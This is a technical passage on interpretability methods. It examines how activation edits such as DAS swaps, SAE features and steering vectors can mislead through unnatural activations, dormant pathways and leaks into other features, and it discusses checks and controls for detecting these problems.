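An edit can also create a combination of values that no prompt produces, and this may activate otherwise inactive parts of the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such combinations are common. They prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations always stays within the natural range only if every combination of coordinate values occurs naturally. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking one coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the other from $(0, 1)$ can give $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc.

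They also measured the problem in language models for three common methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations did from each other.

Their worked example shows how this can mislead. A small circuit has three hidden units that cannot go below zero, and it answers "yes" if their sum is positive. The experimenter subtracts the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation and adds the result to the "no" inputs.

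| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second "yes" input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either "no" input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "no" input after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second "no" input after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited inputs now give "yes", as the experimenter hoped, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit gives "yes" in some contexts and a third answer in others, even though no unedited input would produce that third answer in those contexts.

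Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, because $B$ then can't respond to it. Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem by training DAS to keep its swapped activations close to natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. In a simulated task, this distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and the directions DAS learned worked better on classes absent from their training data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

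A test of direction has to use some unnatural combinations. In the original toy network, $A$ is always 0 or 0.5 when $s = 0$, so a donor value of 1.5 creates a combination that no prompt produces. If the experimenter allowed only natural combinations, the test could no longer distinguish the network with $g = 0$ from the threshold rule. The purpose of the experiment is to break the correlation between $A$ and $s$, so the practical aim is to keep activations as close to natural ones as that allows and to report how far the edits moved them.

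### The dispute over dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the best-known example of an edit that works by an unused route. The example starts with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden units are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the signal travels through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning that nothing depends on it. The output does depend on $h_2$, but that unit is dormant because it never varies.

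Swapping values along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, from a donor with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5. Swapping $h_3$ would have given the same output. But this edit leaves $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the signal, unchanged. Its variation comes from the disconnected unit, $h_1$, and its effect on the output comes from the dormant unit, $h_2$.

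Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap.

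| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP block, swapping one direction has an effect that swapping the whole activation does not, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. There are many such parts because the block's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 and so ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

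In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They first object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the toy example, also fails it. The direction of $h_3$ alone is $(0, 0, 1)$, and its part along the output weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping only that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which removes four fifths of a genuine effect.

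They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The swap in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. A percentage reduction in preference can look large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the model is choosing between two names and the probability of the right one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

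Makelov and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argue that three components with effects like the MLP direction's would together change the answer, and they tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates. They also acknowledge that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of coordinates in the toy network, but argue that relabelling in GPT-2 would require mixing the MLP block's activations with the residual stream's, which is harder to justify.

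The two sides largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues got about 4% and 70% when they repeated the main experiment. For testing whether $A$ drives $B$, the objection to the removal test is convincing, and comparing with the whole activation is more useful. If the block normally carries the information, swapping its whole activation between two prompts that differ only in that information should have an effect. If only swapping a single direction has an effect, that suggests the edit acts through a route the network doesn't normally use. It could also mean that two real contributions cancel, which Makelov and colleagues describe as an equivalent way of viewing the same mathematics.

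### Edits that succeed almost anywhere

If an experimenter searches for the edit with the largest effect, success is weak evidence about the place they edited. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a claim that a few attention heads in the chat model Alpaca-7B encode truthfulness. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true answers from false ones, chosen the 16 of 1,024 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered the model towards the truth by adding a simple direction at each head.

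With those simple edits, the chosen heads clearly beat 16 sets of random heads ($p \approx 10^{-8}$). Wang and Veitch then optimised the edits, using a method for fine-tuning models on pairs of good and bad answers. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads, 5 of 24 random ones matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

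The simple edits made the chosen heads look special because the same activation statistics were used both to choose the heads and to compute the edits. Where a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction computed from the same data is mostly noise, so the random heads received worse edits. A control edit has to be optimised as much as the edit it is compared with.

The result is also a reason to choose the edit to $A$ without reference to $B$. An edit optimised to move $B$ will probably do so by some route, which may bypass $A$. Epidemiologists run a similar risk when they choose variants for their association with the outcome.

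### Different edits that should agree

Epidemiologists' checks for exclusion have counterparts in a network, and some work better there. One check is to compare several edits, which should all give the same effect per unit of $A$.

Suppose three edits each raise $A$ by 0.4 in the leaking network, with $g = 0$. The first uses the SAE's direction and changes $C$ by 0.12. The second uses a direction from an SAE with a different seed and changes $C$ by −0.04. The third changes an earlier neuron that feeds $A$ and does not change $C$. Dividing each change in $C$ by the change in $A$ gives estimates of 0.3, −0.1 and 0. These disagree, so something is wrong.

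As with edits to the prompt, disagreement doesn't show which edit to trust, and valid edits can disagree too.

Agreement between estimates from different edits is only informative if the edits could have leaked differently. Steering by 0.4, steering by 0.8, ablation and a donor swap usually all move the activations along the same direction, so they don't act as four independent instruments. In the toy network, each gives the same wrong estimate of 0.3. MR-Egger would not detect the error, because the leak is exactly proportional to the change in $A$.

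### Quantities that should not move

Another check is to look for changes in things that $A$ can't influence, such as the other features in its layer. If any of them change when the edit is made, the edit changed them directly rather than through $A$. In the example, a researcher who reads every feature in that layer sees $C$ rise by 0.12.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* expresses this as a ratio. It ablates one feature in a small test model, then divides the change in the target by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the edit changes the others, on average, as much as its target.

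Averaging the changes in off-target features can hide an important leak. If $A$ moves by 0.4, $C$ by 0.12 and 999 other features not at all, the ratio of $A$'s change to the off-target average is more than 3,000. A better measure multiplies each off-target feature's change by its effect on $B$, which the gradient gives for small changes, and adds up the products. This sum also catches leaks that are individually trivial. Twenty features that each move by 0.006 and affect $B$ with weight 1 contribute 0.12 in total, the same as $C$ if its weight is also 1.

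Once the researcher has found the leak, they can remove it by subtracting 0.12 along $C$'s direction in the same edit. $B$ then doesn't change, which is correct when $g = 0$. This works for a handful of known features but not for the whole dictionary, because the directions of 65,536 features normally span all 2,304 dimensions, so any nonzero edit has a component along at least one feature other than the target.

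The check misses anything the SAE has no feature for. It can also give false positives with TopK SAEs unless the researcher compares scores instead of values.

### Random directions of matched size

Most steering studies compare their edit with random directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour over 109 combinations of settings, and a gain close to zero for random directions of the same length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends setting the size of an edit as a fraction of the activation's length, which tends to be greater in larger models. It also recommends testing a direction that represents a competing concept and reverses the effect.

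Random edits test whether $B$ responds to any disturbance of that size, but they are a poor test for leaks into related features, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the truth, using the average difference between paired examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour. They compared this direction with three sets of 320 controls: random directions, directions within the eight dimensions where the activations vary most, and directions built from the same pairs with the sign of each difference chosen at random.

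Edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so every edit was scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table gives the cosine similarity between each control and the real direction.

| Directions | Typical size of cosine similarity | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
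| Within the top eight dimensions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same pairs, random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real direction had an effect of 4.23. Random directions are a weak baseline because, in thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to any given direction. In the leaking network, a random edit of size 0.4 would typically move $C$ by about 0.006, so comparing against random edits would make the false effect of 0.3 look highly specific to $A$.

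The directions with random signs are a harder test, partly because some of them closely resemble the real direction. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and all four that outperformed it were above 0.8. The real direction's failure to outperform a near-copy of itself is not evidence of a leak, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the controls align with the real direction.

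When an edit is suspected of leaking through another feature, a better control is to edit that feature directly. Raising $C$ by 0.12 while leaving $A$ alone raises $B$ by 0.12, which accounts for the whole result.

### Holding A fixed after the edit

Epidemiologists cannot hold the supposed cause fixed, but an experimenter working on a network easily can. The experimenter makes an edit upstream of $A$, runs the network as far as $A$'s layer, and sets $A$ back to the value it had without the edit. If $B$ still changes, the edit has a route to $B$ that bypasses $A$. Zhou and colleagues use this hard intervention to distinguish a valid instrument from one with a direct path to the outcome.

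Suppose $A$ affects $B$ with strength $g = 0.5$, $C$ adds to $B$ one for one, and an earlier neuron raises $A$ by 0.4 and $C$ by 0.12. $B$ then rises by $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.32$, an apparent effect of 0.8 per unit of $A$. With $A$ held at its old value, $B$ still rises by 0.12. Subtracting that from 0.32 leaves 0.2, and dividing by 0.4 gives the correct 0.5. The subtraction is only valid if $A$'s effect on $B$ doesn't depend on $C$.

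The check fails when the experimenter uses the same faulty direction for both the edit and the block. If the edit adds 0.4 along the SAE's direction and the block subtracts 0.4 along it, the block also reverses the leak into $C$. $B$ then returns to its old value, so the edit seems to have acted entirely through $A$.

### When every edit leaks alike

How well the checks work depends on where the leak comes from. The table covers the toy network with $g = 0$.

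| Check | The edited neuron feeds both A and C | A's learned direction contains some of C | The same, and the SAE has no feature for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an edit by another route | Detects | Misses if both use the faulty direction | Misses if both use the faulty direction |
| Read the other features in A's layer | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Compare with random directions | Misses | Misses | Misses |
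| Hold A fixed after the edit | Detects | Misses if the block uses the faulty direction | Misses if the block uses the faulty direction |

In the last column, an experiment can pass all four checks and still be wrong. A second SAE may not help, because both SAEs can learn the same mixture if $A$ and $C$ usually occur together in the training text.

Access to the weights doesn't solve this either. The gradient gives the exact effect of a small edit, here $g + 0.3$ per unit of $A$, but this is the total effect of the whole direction, and the gradient cannot show how much of it acts through $A$.

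To distinguish an effect that passes through $A$ from a direct effect of the edit on $C$, the researcher needs evidence about what else changes when $A$ changes naturally. The researcher can collect pairs of prompts that differ in the concept behind $A$ but otherwise match, and compare the differences in their activations with the learned direction. If the learned direction includes a component that the natural differences lack, that component is probably a leak, and the researcher can remove it and repeat the test. If the concepts behind $A$ and $C$ change together in every available text, no such pairs exist, and the experiment can only measure the combined effect of changing both.
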